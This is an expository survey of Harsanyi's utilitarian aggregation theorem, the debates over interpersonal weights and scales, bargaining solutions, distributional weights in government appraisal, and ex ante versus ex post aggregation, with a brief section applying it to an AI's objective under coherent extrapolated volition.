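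The condition means that the observer's utility for being Ann is Ann's own vNM utility, possibly with a different unit and zero. The observer's expected utility for an option is the average of her utilities for being Ann, Bob and Cat under it. She therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of the three people's utilities. The weights depend on how she compares one person's life with another's (the extended preferences discussed earlier), so a different observer may have different weights. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to defend maximin, but he did not let the people in it use probabilities.

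### Is it a sum of well-being?

Both theorems produce a sum of vNM utilities, whereas Bentham wanted a sum of happiness. Sen objected in the 1970s and 1980s that Harsanyi had not connected vNM utility to happiness. These utilities summarise choices among lotteries, so in the earlier example Ann's utility for y rises if she becomes more cautious, even if she enjoys y no more.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the sum of vNM utilities can rank outcomes differently from the sum of well-being. Suppose that well-being has a scale that is the same for everyone, and that each person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them averse to risk. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In another, the first has 10 and the second has none. A utilitarian is indifferent, because total well-being is the same in both. The sum of vNM utilities is about 4.5 in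 the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the group in Harsanyi's theorem prefers the equal outcome if its members have equal weights. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to benefiting those who have less. The theorem is compatible with both prioritarianism and utilitarianism. It establishes that the group's attitude to inequality in well-being has to match its members' attitude to risk in well-being.

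John Weymark, who stated Sen's objection formally in 1991, added that the social ranking need not even be written as a sum. The vNM axioms concern only which lotteries a person prefers, so we can also represent Ann's preferences by the cube of her expected utility, which puts all lotteries in the same order. If we do this for everyone, the same social ranking is represented by a weighted sum of the cube roots of these new utilities. Sen accordingly described the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how a ranking can be written.

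Harsanyi never quite answered Sen. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes an exchange in which Harsanyi accused Sen of a "camouflage operation": wanting to rank policies by a sum of vNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Sen imagined a dialogue in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers stand for, if not choices between lotteries, and is told that they come from introspection. Harsanyi's defenders have tried to give a better answer than he did.

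### Defining well-being through risk

Broome identifies the missing premise as *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives them at least as much expected well-being. Given this premise, vNM utility and well-being differ only in unit and zero, and the sum of utilities is a weighted sum of well-being. But Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight as a claim about prudence. It implies that a gamble with even odds of doubling your well-being or reducing it to zero is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have.

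He suggests that we may not have a clear idea of how much better one life is than another until we think about risk. If so, we can use the hypothesis as a definition. Ann's choices between y and lotteries over x and z would then *define* the step from z to y as one and a half times the step from y to x.

This reply assumes that nothing else already fixes the size of the steps, and that choices under risk are the best way to fix it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other methods. We could count just-noticeable increments of pleasure, as Edgeworth did, or ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. We could also ask whether exchanging z for y would be a greater improvement than exchanging y for x, which involves no lotteries and no adding. If people can answer such questions, and their answers disagree with their vNM utilities, defining well-being through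 risk looks arbitrary.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse uses a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat the numbers as more than a ranking. He argues that a second proposal by Broome works only by adding judgments about the strength of preferences to the vNM axioms.

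Greaves explains the whole dispute by the fact that the size of the steps was never fixed. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume, even though all three measures rank packages in the same order. In Greaves's view, "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People agreed well enough about which lives were better, but their usage didn't settle which of several scales they meant. Harsanyi picked one of the permissible scales and proved that on this scale the good is a weighted sum. He should have said that he was choosing a scale, but he was still talking about well-being.

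This works only if the vNM scale is one of the things "well-being" could already have meant and no rival fits earlier usage clearly better. Greaves knows of only three attempts to fix a scale without relying on vNM utility. One adds up contributions from health, education, housing and so on. It works only if each contributes independently of the rest, which she finds implausible. The other two assume that well-being is happiness. One counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and the other uses whatever physical quantity in the brain happiness depends on. She sees no particular reason to think that such a scale would track how much a change matters, whereas the vNM scale comes from judgments about how much changes matter. She calls her conclusion tentative.

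If Greaves is right, Sen and Harsanyi are arguing about how to use a word. Harsanyi has then also shown less than he might seem to, because a prioritarian can adopt another permissible scale and describe the same social ranking as giving priority to the worse-off. The theorem's substantive claim is its restriction on social rankings, such as the exclusion of v, and that restriction holds whatever we call the numbers.

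### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead assume, as Sen asked, that well-being has a meaningful scale of its own. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Their crucial assumption is that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the utilitarian's ranking by total well-being must also be a ranking by a weighted sum of vNM utilities.

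The two sums can agree only if each person's vNM utility is a linear function of their well-being. Suppose the utilitarian's vNM utility is F(s + t) = g(s) + h(t), where s and t are Ann's and Bob's well-being. Moving any amount of well-being from Bob to Ann leaves the total unchanged, so g must rise by as much as h falls. For a given amount, the fall in h depends only on where Bob started, so the rise in g must be the same wherever Ann started. A continuous function that rises by equal amounts for equal steps is a straight line.

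If the vNM numbers measure well-being in this way, any group that meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, even if its members know nothing of utilitarianism. The proof also requires the available options to vary enough in what they give different people. If the options were all public goods, for instance, the proof would require that no two people have the same preferences.

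A utilitarian could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the extension to lotteries. If people are cautious about their own well-being, as in the square-root example, a utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being will sometimes choose a gamble that everyone would rather avoid, which violates Pareto. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend this, but the position seems coherent for someone who thinks the caution is a mistake. The two authors regard doubts about the vNM and Pareto conditions themselves as the more serious way to avoid the conclusion.

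Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no determinate scale apart from vNM utility, the well-being numbers that Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof starts from are "uninterpreted mathematics". The replies to Sen therefore can't simply be combined, because Broome and Greaves need the scale of well-being to be open before Harsanyi's theorem is applied, while Fleurbaey and Mongin need it to be already settled.

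### Weights that stay the same

Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem starts from one table of utilities, and the weights it produces may apply only to that table. If Ann's tastes change, the theorem still guarantees a set of weights, but they could change from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 5 and 1. A utilitarian, however, gives everyone the same weight regardless of their tastes.

Mongin (1994) answered this in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* by considering a rule that returns a social ranking for every possible table of vNM utilities, as in Sen's framework. He assumes that each ranking satisfies the vNM axioms and that the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and IIA. If there are at least three outcomes, a single set of weights then works for every table, and it is unique up to a common scale factor. If the rule must also ignore people's names, the weights are equal.

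His proof is linked to d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, which derives the sum from comparable units without mentioning risk. As in their proof, the group can compare lists of utilities directly. The vNM axiom of independence implies that mixing two lists with the same third list never changes their order. Mixing with a list of zeros shrinks both lists by the same factor, and mixing with any other list also adds the same amounts to both. So the order stays the same when the common unit or any person's zero changes. D'Aspremont and Gevers state this condition as comparability of units but not levels, and Mongin shows that it is equivalent to independence here.

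The premises therefore already assume comparisons between people. Doubling the numbers in Ann's column leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but with fixed equal weights it changes the winner from y to x. The rule has to treat the new numbers as new information. If we forbid this, only dictatorships remain, a result of Sen's that Mongin proves again for lotteries. His answer to Sen is therefore good for people who think that utilities already have a common unit, but it doesn't help those who hoped that risk would supply one.

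Mongin thinks the theorem works best as a negative argument. A person who accepts IIA, strong Pareto and the vNM axioms for both individuals and society cannot consistently favour maximin when judging how income is distributed. He leaves open whether vNM utilities measure the intensity of preferences. He holds that neither logic nor the experimental evidence settles this question, and that only a moral claim could.

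### Near-unanimity and indecision

Real groups seldom follow the axioms exactly, but Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations of Pareto still leave W close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. If W(p) is never more than a fixed amount ε below W(q) when everyone finds p at least as good as q, then some weighted sum plus a constant, with no negative weights, differs from W by at most ε/2 for every lottery.

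If the group adds everyone's utilities but gives v a bonus of 6 for treating people equally, v scores 12 + 6 = 18 and beats y, which scores 16. The worst violation of Pareto involves a lottery that yields x, y, z and w with probabilities of about 39.9, 29.5, 13.0 and 17.6 per cent. The lottery gives each person an expected utility of 4, as v does, so everyone is indifferent between the two. But the lottery scores 12 and v scores 18, so ε is 6. Compared with the plain sum plus 3, the group's score is 3 higher for v and 3 lower for x, y, z and w. The largest gap is therefore half of ε, and no other weights could make it smaller.

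ε is measured in units of the group's utility, so its size is meaningful only relative to the range of that utility. If ε is as large as the whole range, a constant already approximates the group's utility to within ε, and the result is trivial. Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition, so the group must still satisfy the vNM axioms exactly.

Another idealisation is that everybody can rank every pair of lotteries. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each person a set of utility functions instead of one. The person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q only if every function in the set gives p at least as much expected utility, and otherwise may reserve judgment. The group has such a set too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown in 2015 that, under the Pareto condition, each of the group's functions is a weighted sum of functions,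 one from each member's set. But the condition lets the group ignore some of the members' functions, so the group can be more decisive than its members.

Kurata and Nakamura add a condition they call Pareto*: if no member finds p at least as good as q, the group must not either. They assume that all the functions agree on some pair of outcomes, like z and w. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for *every* way of picking one function from each person, the group has a function that is a weighted sum of those picked. If all the members share the same set of functions, the two conditions together require the group to have that set too, apart from changes of unit and zero.

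Suppose Ann is sure that y ranks between x and z but can't decide whether its utility is 4, 8 or something in between. With equal weights, the total for y lies between 14 and 18, while the total for x is 15. Pareto alone would let the group settle on 8 for Ann and declare y the winner. If Pareto* also holds and the weights are always equal, the group has to keep the whole range and reserve judgment between x and y. But Pareto* doesn't require the weights to be the same for every combination of utility functions, so a group with incomplete preferences may have no fixed rate for trading one member's utility against another's.

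### From the theorem to an AI's objective

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post assumes that each person and the AI satisfy the vNM axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that there is some pair of options on which everyone agrees. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The post warns that any other objective, including one with a separate term for equality, could lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

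The warning is correct. For example, an AI with the objective of the group that gave v a bonus of 6 would choose v over an equal chance of x, y and z, although all three people prefer the lottery. One commenter seems right to ask how likely such a conflict is and how large the loss would be. Nascimento showed that a small bonus for equality can produce only small violations of Pareto, measured on the AI's own scale. Here, choosing v lowers expected utility by about 1.3 for Ann, 0.7 for Bob and 1 for Cat, but guarantees that nobody ends up with 0. A designer could accept that trade without being confused.

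Another commenter described a conflict with bargaining. One agent gets utility 1 if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 90 per cent becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If they toss a fair coin for the universe, each has a 50 per cent chance. An AI that refuses to leave either agent worse off than fighting must prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome, which the vNM axioms forbid. An AI that maximises the sum is indifferent among all three options if the weights are equal, and gives everything to one side if they are unequal. The agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner, but, as the commenter replied, this AI would not embody their joint preferences. Agents who can block the project might reasonably insist on a fair procedure, and the theorem gives them no reason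 not to.

The premises about people are also doubtful. Humans violate the vNM axioms, so the post treats them as having underlying preferences that satisfy the axioms but only imperfectly guide what they do. The AI would then add up the utilities of idealised people. If the evidence fits several idealisations, it faces the indecision that Kurata and Nakamura describe. The post also fixes the population and its preferences in advance, because otherwise the AI could raise its total by creating people who are easy to please or changing what existing people want. The theorem can fail when people disagree about probabilities, as a later section explains.

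Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is weaker than it seems. The post requires the AI to side with people only when *all* of them strictly prefer something, which allows weights of zero. An AI that gives its owner a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0 satisfies all the axioms, because whenever everyone prefers one option, so does the owner. Strong Pareto would rule this out but would still permit a weight of one in a billion for each of the others.

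## How the weights in the sum are set

A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights. In the example of Ann, Bob and Cat, the theorem rules out only w, and the choice among x, y and z depends on the weights. Give Bob's and Cat's utilities a weight of 1 each and Ann's a weight of a. The totals are then 10a + 5 for x, 6a + 10 for y and 14 for z. Option z has the highest total if a is less than 2/3, y if a is between 2/3 and 1.25, and x if a is greater than 1.25.

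Doubling Ann's weight has the same effect as doubling all her figures, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone sets the units. Any rule for setting the units is therefore also a rule for setting the weights.

Harsanyi's theorem allows the weights to depend on people's preferences. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives two examples. A paternalistic planner who thinks it is bad taste to prefer option a to option b could give almost no weight to anyone who does. Another planner could protect minorities by giving extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's.

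### The same range for everyone

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds them up. If maxᵢ and minᵢ are person i's highest and lowest utilities, the score of an option o is

W(o) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(o) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Person i's weight is 1 divided by the range of their utilities. Doubling Ann's figures doubles her range and halves her weight, so the ranking depends only on people's vNM preferences. The rule counts a one-point rise in the probability of a person's best option, at the expense of their worst, equally for everyone. For x, y and z, it gives these scores:

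| Option | Ann | Bob | Cat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| y | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| z | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that only this rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They replace IIA with the condition that changes in how people feel about *redundant* options must not affect the ranking of the rest. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. For example, v is redundant if x, y, z and w are all possible, because one lottery over those four gives each person an expected utility of 4, just as v does.

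Börgers and Choo derive the rule more simply. They assume that the planner satisfies a Pareto condition and that the rate at which the planner trades Ann's utility against Bob's depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. This excludes the extra weight for minorities. The condition about redundant options then excludes the penalty for bad taste, and anonymity makes the weights equal. The proof requires more than six times as many options as people. They think this is reasonable because there are probably many more possible income tax codes than American citizens. They offer the axioms as a way to describe a planner's choices and take no position on whether a planner should follow them.

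Karni and Weymark (2024) add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. It applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everybody else is indifferent. The axioms yield relative utilitarianism only if the strength of each person's preference is measured relative to the distance between that person's worst and best options. The main dispute is whether this is the right measure.

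### Toys and a dying child

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue against independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with an example they credit to Pearce. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. The chooser then learns that the four would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Almost everyone would now choose y. Under IIA the choice cannot change, because the five children's preferences between x and y are the same as before.

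Peitler and Schlag supply the missing information by adding four outcomes that nobody can currently choose. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. An extra toy matters very little compared with dying, so if we normalise over all six outcomes, the first four children each have a utility of 1 for x and just under 1 for y. The fifth has 0 for x and close to 1 for y. The sum is 4 for x and nearly 5 for y.

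The example convincingly refutes the combination of IIA with a refusal to compare people, but not IIA alone. If we could compare the children's gains directly, an ordinary sum would choose y and still satisfy IIA. Dhillon and Mertens make the same connection. They say that if we know only people's preferences, we have to look at how two people rank x and y against other options to tell whether one prefers x to y more strongly than the other prefers y to x.

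Peitler and Schlag split Arrow's condition into two requirements. The first, which they call IIA, is that the ranking of the available options must not depend on preferences about unavailable ones. The second, *menu independence*, is that removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of those that remain. They doubt menu independence too, and cite Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two.

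They weaken each requirement in turn so that it applies only to *comparable* options. An option is comparable to others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. The lottery may differ from person to person, so v is comparable to x, y and z even without w, since v's utility of 4 lies between each person's best and worst among those three. A group that satisfies the vNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity must normalise utilities over the available options if it keeps IIA and weakens menu independence. If it instead keeps menu independence and weakens IIA, it must normalise over all options possible in the setting, available or not.

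The proof adds three imaginary options, each as good as the best option for one person and as bad as the worst for the other two. Their normalised utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If these were the only options, a group that treats its members alike would be indifferent among them. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks them by a weighted sum. Their scores are the three weights, so the weights are equal. The imaginary options are comparable to x, y and z, and vice versa. We can therefore add x, y and z to the menu and then remove the imaginary options without changing the weights. With n people, the theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options, which is ten for Ann, Bob and Cat.

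The version that keeps IIA gives the wrong answer for the children. If only x and y are on the menu, every child assigns 1 to one and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to 1. With two options, normalising over the menu is the same as majority voting. Peitler and Schlag recommend this version for bargaining and the other version for public policy. They also warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

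### An option that nobody would choose

Normalising over the menu has a cost, which appears when w joins x, y and z:

| Option | Without w | With w |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| y | 0.6 + 1 + 0 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 1 + 0 = 1.8 |
| z | 0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.9 |
| w | | 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

Adding w changes the winner from y to z, although everyone ranks w below z and nobody's opinion of x, y or z has changed. Ann dislikes w so much that including it doubles her range, from 10 to 20. This halves her weight to 0.5 relative to Bob's and Cat's, which is below the 2/3 that y needs to win. Her strong dislike of w, which isn't a serious option, therefore reduces her influence over the choice among x, y and z.

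If we normalise over every possible option, z wins whether or not w is available. That is consistent, but someone then has to decide whether w is possible enough to count. An option that is even worse for Ann would reduce her weight further.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* recounts that Arrow called the sum of 0–1 utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. The paper's own remedy is to measure each person's range only over Pareto-efficient lotteries. In the example these are x, y, z and the lotteries over them, so all three ranges are 10 and y wins with or without w. The remedy works for options that are worse for everyone than some alternative, but other options can still change which one wins. Suppose a new option gives Ann 20 and everyone else nothing. It is efficient, because nothing else is as good for Ann, so her range doubles again. The totals are then 1.0 for x, 1.3 for y, 1.4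 for z and 1.0 for the new option, so z wins instead of y.

Computer scientists who study how to allocate items often use another scale, on which each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. Someone who wants only one item gives it 1, while someone who likes ten items equally gives each of them 0.1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, observes that if people's real utilities aren't normalised, using normalised ones needs a justification. The same applies to the 0–1 scale. Reading it as a measure of how much people care assumes that everyone cares equally about the gap between their best and worst options. We can avoid that assumption by treating the scale as a way to give everyone an equal say, but then the total no longer measures how well off people are.

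### The same variance for everyone

A person's range depends only on their best and worst options. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 for equalising the variance of people's utilities instead, which means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and also half the average squared difference in utility between two options drawn at random. Equal variances therefore give everyone the same influence, as measured by squared differences in utility, averaged over all the comparisons the group might make.

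Across x, y and z, the standard deviation is 4.11 for Ann and Bob and 4.08 for Cat, so the weights are almost the same as before, and y wins. The two methods can pick different winners when people with the same range spread their options differently within it. Suppose there are 100 options. One voter likes only option a and is indifferent among the other 99. Five voters like the same 50 options, which don't include a, and dislike the rest. On the 0–1 scale, any of those 50 options beats a by 5 to 1. But the single voter's standard deviation is about 0.0995 and everyone else's is 0.5. After we divide by these, a scores 10.05 and each of the 50 options scores 5 × 2 = 10, so a wins.

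This result is hard to defend as a measure of welfare, because nothing in the example suggests that the single voter cares more about a than each of the others cares about their own favourite. We can defend it as compensation, since the single voter has no stake in most comparisons and so gets more weight in the few that involve a.

Variance also depends on how likely each option is, or on how many times it appears in the list. If we list x three times under different names, the totals become 4.13 for x, 4.08 for y and 4.18 for z, so z wins. Duplicates don't affect ranges. Variance doesn't solve the problem with w either, because adding w again makes z win, by 3.9 to 3.6 for y. The main practical argument for variance is that exaggerating one's utilities increases their variance and so reduces one's weight (a later section discusses misreporting).

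### Bargaining instead of weighing

Bargaining theory fixes a benchmark instead of a unit. This *disagreement point* is what each person gets if the group fails to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Peitler and Schlag state for two people, gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

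Suppose Ann and Bob have to agree on x, y or a lottery between them, and each gets 0 if they don't. If y has probability t, Ann expects 10 − 4t and Bob expects 10t. The product of these is largest at t = 1, so the Nash solution is y, which gives Ann 6 and Bob 10. Each could gain at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires 10 − 4t = 10t. Then t = 5/7, and each expects about 7.1.

Rescaling a person's utilities changes neither the Nash solution, as we have already seen, nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Doubling Ann's figures doubles both her actual gain and her largest possible gain, so the fraction stays the same. Adding a constant to her figures shifts her disagreement point by the same amount, so her gains don't change.

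However, neither solution maximises a fixed weighted sum. If Cat is included again, lotteries over x, y and z are allowed, and everyone still gets 0 without an agreement, the Nash solution is a lottery with probabilities of about 29, 41 and 30 per cent. It gives Ann and Bob 5.3 each and Cat 4.4. A small change in one person's utility changes the logarithm of the product by that amount divided by the person's gain. Close to the solution, the product therefore behaves like a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain. The weights here are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 6, but, as with Negishi weights, we can calculate them only after finding the outcome. With these weights, x, y and z all score 80, and so does every lottery over them, so the weighted sum gives no reason to choose the Nash lottery over the others.

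Peitler and Schlag prove that no ranking that satisfies the vNM axioms could do better. If one option gives two people gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, both solutions choose a fair coin toss between the options over either one on its own. But, as with the paperclips and staples, a group with vNM preferences can't rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes.

Their own solution assigns each person a utility of 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at their best acceptable outcome, then adds the utilities. This satisfies the vNM axioms, but in the example it chooses y, which gives Cat 0, the same as she would get without an agreement. The Nash solution would never choose y, because the Nash product for y is 0. An arbitrator must give up either the vNM axioms or the guarantee that everyone gains from the deal.

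The disagreement point can matter as much as the weights do in a sum. If the group ends up with w when talks fail, the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 25 per cent chance of y and a 75 per cent chance of z. Ann's expected utility drops from 5.3 to 1.5, while Cat's rises from 4.4 to 7.5. Ann has by far the most to lose from w, so just escaping it counts as a large gain for her. If Bob and Cat could bring about w, they would benefit from threatening to do so.

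One way to remove such threats is to choose a benchmark that nobody controls, such as picking one of the three people at random and letting that person decide. This gives x, y and z equal chances. That lottery is already efficient, meaning that no agreement could make anyone better off without harming somebody else, so the solution is the benchmark itself. When the members of a group can leave, what they would get by leaving is a natural benchmark. A government that sets taxes for people who can't leave has to choose the benchmark on ethical grounds.

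### When money is the unit

Economists who evaluate policies usually add up gains measured in money, which also sets the weights. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist with zero costs who may or may not be allowed to charge students less than adults. The table shows consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. The last column shows each group's surplus divided by what it would be if the product were free, added up for groups of equal size.

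| Policy | Students | Adults | Total | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices ($20 and $35) | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| One price ($30) | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 + 0.33 = 0.39 |

A single price is better in dollars, but separate prices are better on the normalised scale unless students make up less than about 29 per cent of the customers. The usual defence of using dollars is that the winners could compensate the losers. With a single price, both groups would be better off if the adults paid the students between $7,500 and $18,750, but without a payment the students would be worse off.

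Measuring surplus in money can also rank options differently from measuring it in another good. Suppose one person would pay €3 for a litre of fuel and another would pay only €0.50. Giving the first person a litre is worth €3, so it looks better than giving the second person €2. Measured in litres, the second gift looks better, because it is worth 4 litres to the second person and the first gift is worth only 1 litre to the first. Peitler and Schlag use a case like this to show that total surplus depends on which good we treat as money.

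Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey explain in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) that averaging people's gains in money is one of many ways to choose units of utility. They cite work by Backus and colleagues showing that the implied weights favour people with high incomes. They suggest also reporting the median gain, which doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. But ranking policies by the median gain violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition.

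Distributional weights are meant to correct for the fact that money matters more to people who have less of it. To derive them, assume that everyone gets the same utility from the same income, and that the value of an extra pound falls by η per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. Marginal utility at income c is then proportional to c^−η, so a small gain of g pounds adds g × c^−η to total utility. Dividing by marginal utility at the median income m expresses the result in pounds to a person on the median income:

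weight = c^−η / m^−η = (m/c)^η.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising spending, uses this formula with η = 1.3. The weight depends on how a group's median income compares with the national median, after adjusting for household size. A pound counts as £2.46 for a group on half the national median and £0.41 for a group on twice the national median. Moving £1,000 from the richer group to the poorer one leaves the unweighted total unchanged but raises the weighted total by about £2,060.

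Everyone's utility has the same weight in this calculation, and the distributional weights only convert pounds into utility. A person can therefore accept the distributional weights without believing that the poor deserve special priority. They depend on the assumption that people with equal incomes gain equally from a pound, a convention of equal capacities that Robbins accepted but considered unscientific.

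The weights also depend on η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 from earlier guidance and research, which would make a pound for the poorer group worth £2.00, £2.46 or £2.83. The guidance uses 1.0 when comparing the present with a richer future. It is hard to see why the value of money should fall faster with income when we compare two people than when we compare two years.

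British officials who apply the weights must show the unweighted results next to the weighted ones and work out who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market to another. If a faster railway raises rents nearby, for instance, some of the benefit goes to landlords instead of passengers, and that part should be given the landlords' weight.

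The United States has dropped such weights from Circular A-4, its main guidance on regulation. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the November 2023 revision added the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income. The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

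*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that the weights expressed the Biden administration's view of social welfare rather than society's. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends them as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it. The objection is partly fair, since no measurement settles what society values, but it applies equally to unweighted dollars, which are the special case η = 0. An analyst who omits the weights assumes either that a dollar is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, or that someone will compensate the losers.

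### Carbon in German euros

Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, uses similar weights across the whole world to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* recommends a value of €990 for 2025 emissions if future generations' welfare counts as much as our own, and €345 if it is discounted by 1 per cent a year. *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) raises these to €1,000 and €350 for 2026. The underlying model covers only agriculture, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and rising sea levels, so the agency expects the full cost to be much higher.

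The agency explains that a destroyed house costs less to replace in a poor country than in a rich one, but its loss harms the people who lived there at least as much. It therefore values damage as if the whole world had Germany's income. If η is 1, the weights do exactly this for losses proportional to income. A family that earns a fifth of the German average and loses a tenth of its income loses a fifth as many euros as an average German family losing the same share, but each euro has a weight of 5. Negishi weights instead cancel the extra value of money to the poor. The agency ignores differences in income within Germany, so a loss to a poor German household counts the same as an equal loss to a rich one.

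The €990 is valued at German incomes, so we can compare it directly only with costs that people on those incomes pay. Eser and colleagues tell users in other countries to adjust the values to local incomes. If η is 1, the value in a country with a fifth of Germany's income is €198. Cutting a tonne of emissions for €300 is then well worth it if Germans pay, but not if people in the poorer country do, even though the tonne does the same damage either way.

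## Whether to average over chances before or after combining people

Scoring a decision for a group when the result depends on chance takes two steps, averaging over the possible outcomes and combining the people's utilities. With a weighted sum, the order of the steps makes no difference, because expectation is linear. Suppose some rule W also gives the same score in either order. Then for a fair coin flip between any two lists of utilities s and t, W(½s + ½t) = ½W(s) + ½W(t), and the corresponding equation holds for a biased coin. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, it follows that W must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

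Anyone who wants a different rule must therefore choose an order. An ex ante rule combines people's expected utilities, while an ex post rule combines their utilities within each possible outcome and then averages the totals over the outcomes.

Suppose Ann and Bob can have 4 each for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Assume we can compare their utility levels, and the rule is to maximise the minimum.

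| Option | Sum | Minimum, ex post | Minimum, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 0) for certain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 10) for certain | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Applied ex post, the rule selects 4 each over the coin toss, because somebody gets 0 however the coin lands. But Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the toss and prefer it, so the rule violates ex ante Pareto.

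Applied ex ante, the rule selects the toss, as they do. But it scores the toss at 5 and each of its results at 0. Under the vNM independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either, so the toss should also score 0. The rule also ranks 4 each above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). An official who follows it will choose the toss knowing that, whatever happens, she will consider the result worse than the option she turned down. This violates *statewise dominance*, the requirement to rank one option above another if its result is better however things turn out.

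*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives a larger example. Suppose climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and that either way the distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would have been without the change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless despite being certain that its outcome will be terrible. Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares our values and knows what will happen. We would follow that adviser, and when one option dominates another, we already know what the advice would be.

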